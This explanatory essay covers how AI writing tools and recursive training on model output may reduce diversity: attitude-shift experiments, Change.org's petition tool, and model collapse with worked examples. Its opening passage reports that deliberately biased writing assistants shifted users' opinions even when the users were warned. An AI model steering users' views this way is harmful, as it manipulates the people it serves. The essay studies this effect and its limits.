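A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended the result to other topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting by people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, and even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Mor Naaman, one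 of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not help.

All these assistants were one-sided by design. Ordinary chatbots took sides much more evenly in the newspaper debates that Kim and colleagues studied. The experiments therefore show how much biased suggestions can influence people, and the effect of current chatbots may be much smaller. They also don't show whether an argument becomes rarer in people's writing when an assistant never suggests it.

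### Published text

In October 2023, the petition website Change.org gave all users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Australian users got it eleven weeks later, and this delay provided an unusually good test outside the laboratory. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in these countries.

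Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23% of the starting level of 0.240, but vocabulary within each petition became about 6% more varied. The median petition grew from 110 words to roughly 164, and verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles. Raters judged the writing better and more persuasive, but petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a comment.

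The delayed launch in Australia makes it likely that the tool caused these changes. The changes do not show that people campaigned for fewer causes, because users still described the cause themselves and embedding similarity also reflects style and possibly length. Every draft came from the same model with the same hidden prompt, so the effect could be larger than on sites where people use different chatbots.

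Evidence from other published text mostly concerns words and style. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews reports that stylistic variety has fallen on Reddit and in scientific writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study in which words that ChatGPT favours abruptly became more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release.

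People don't edit spontaneous speech with a chatbot, so if ChatGPT caused the rise in spoken use of these words, people must have picked them up from its text or from one another. But someone who says "delve into" instead of "look at" may be expressing the same idea as before, and an argument could vanish from a field's papers without noticeably changing word frequencies.

The limited evidence on content suggests that mainly style has changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, which found that writing became more uniform but its core content stayed the same. Testing whether ideas have been lost would require classifying the arguments in texts from before and after chatbots came into use, and accounting for changes in subject and authorship.

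### How repeated training loses rare content

Some of the text that models write ends up in the training data of later models. Rare content can then disappear by chance, even if every model copies its training data perfectly.

Suppose 2 of 100 human essays make a particular argument. A model learns the proportions exactly and writes 100 new essays, which become the entire training set for the next model, and so on. The first new set has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of lacking the argument. If the set contains it once, the next model gives it a probability of 1%, and the following set has a 37% chance of lacking it. Once a set lacks the argument, no later model can produce it. The chance that the argument has disappeared is 28% after two rounds and about 70% after ten.

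The argument's average share across runs stays at 2% throughout, because it becomes common in a few of them. If the process continued indefinitely, the argument would disappear from 98% of runs and replace everything else in the remaining 2%. A real language model would still give the argument some probability, but possibly too little for it ever to appear.

Keeping the original essays prevents this. If each round adds 100 model essays and nobody deletes anything, the two human examples always remain. Each new set also changes the overall proportions less than the one before. The standard deviation of the argument's share never exceeds about 1.1 percentage points.

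Models that favour common answers create a second problem. Suppose the argument is the rarer of two one-token answers, and each model samples at a temperature of 0.8. Ignoring random variation, the argument's share of the training data shrinks from one model to the next.

| Training data for each new model | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 2% | 0.8% | 0.05% | 0% |
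| All earlier human and model text | 2% | 1.4% | 0.9% | falls slowly towards 0% |
| Half new human text, half the previous model's output | 2% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Keeping old human text only slows this loss, because model text makes up a growing share of the total. A steady supply of new human text stops the decline, though at a level below the original 2%.

### Model collapse and the value of human data

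Researchers call the damage from repeated training on model output "model collapse". *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, with showing that such training can erode the tail of a distribution and reduce diversity. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes collapse to three kinds of error that build up over successive models: samples are finite, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best model it could. The review concludes that collapse is inevitable if each model trains only on the output of earlier ones.

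The main reply to the most alarming forecasts is that developers do not need to discard their human text. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating human and model data prevented complete collapse. However, a model can avoid complete collapse and still lose rare categories. The studies also concern repeated estimates of bell curves and diffusion models, which are best known for generating images, so the result may not fully apply to language models.

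Studies of training on a mix of real and model-made data have produced widely varying results. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a small proportion of model-made data greatly harmed performance in some settings, while in others researchers reduced collapse or avoided it entirely. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several, including any increase in error compared with training on real data alone, and the loss of rare data. A model could meet one of these two definitions but not the other.

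*SynthSentry* (2026) cites theoretical work in which repeated training cuts off the rarest part of the distribution instead of thinning the whole tail evenly. A model could then lose the rarest facts and still perform well on common questions, so its average quality is a poor guide to how well it has kept the tail.

Filtering out bad model text can worsen the loss of diversity. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied organisations that each judge artificial data against their own incomplete records. A hospital that had never treated a rare disease might reject realistic artificial records of it as errors. The researchers proved that such filtering speeds up collapse, and they reduced the loss of diversity by building a shared reference from several organisations without pooling their raw data. Filtering essays with reward models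 could have a similar effect, because those models tend to score common arguments higher.

Human text is also getting harder to identify. Corpus and colleagues estimate that the Change.org tool wrote more than half of the petitions posted by people who had access to it, and those petitions appeared under the users' names. Developers can avoid this problem by using text from before chatbots, but that text doesn't cover later events or discoveries.
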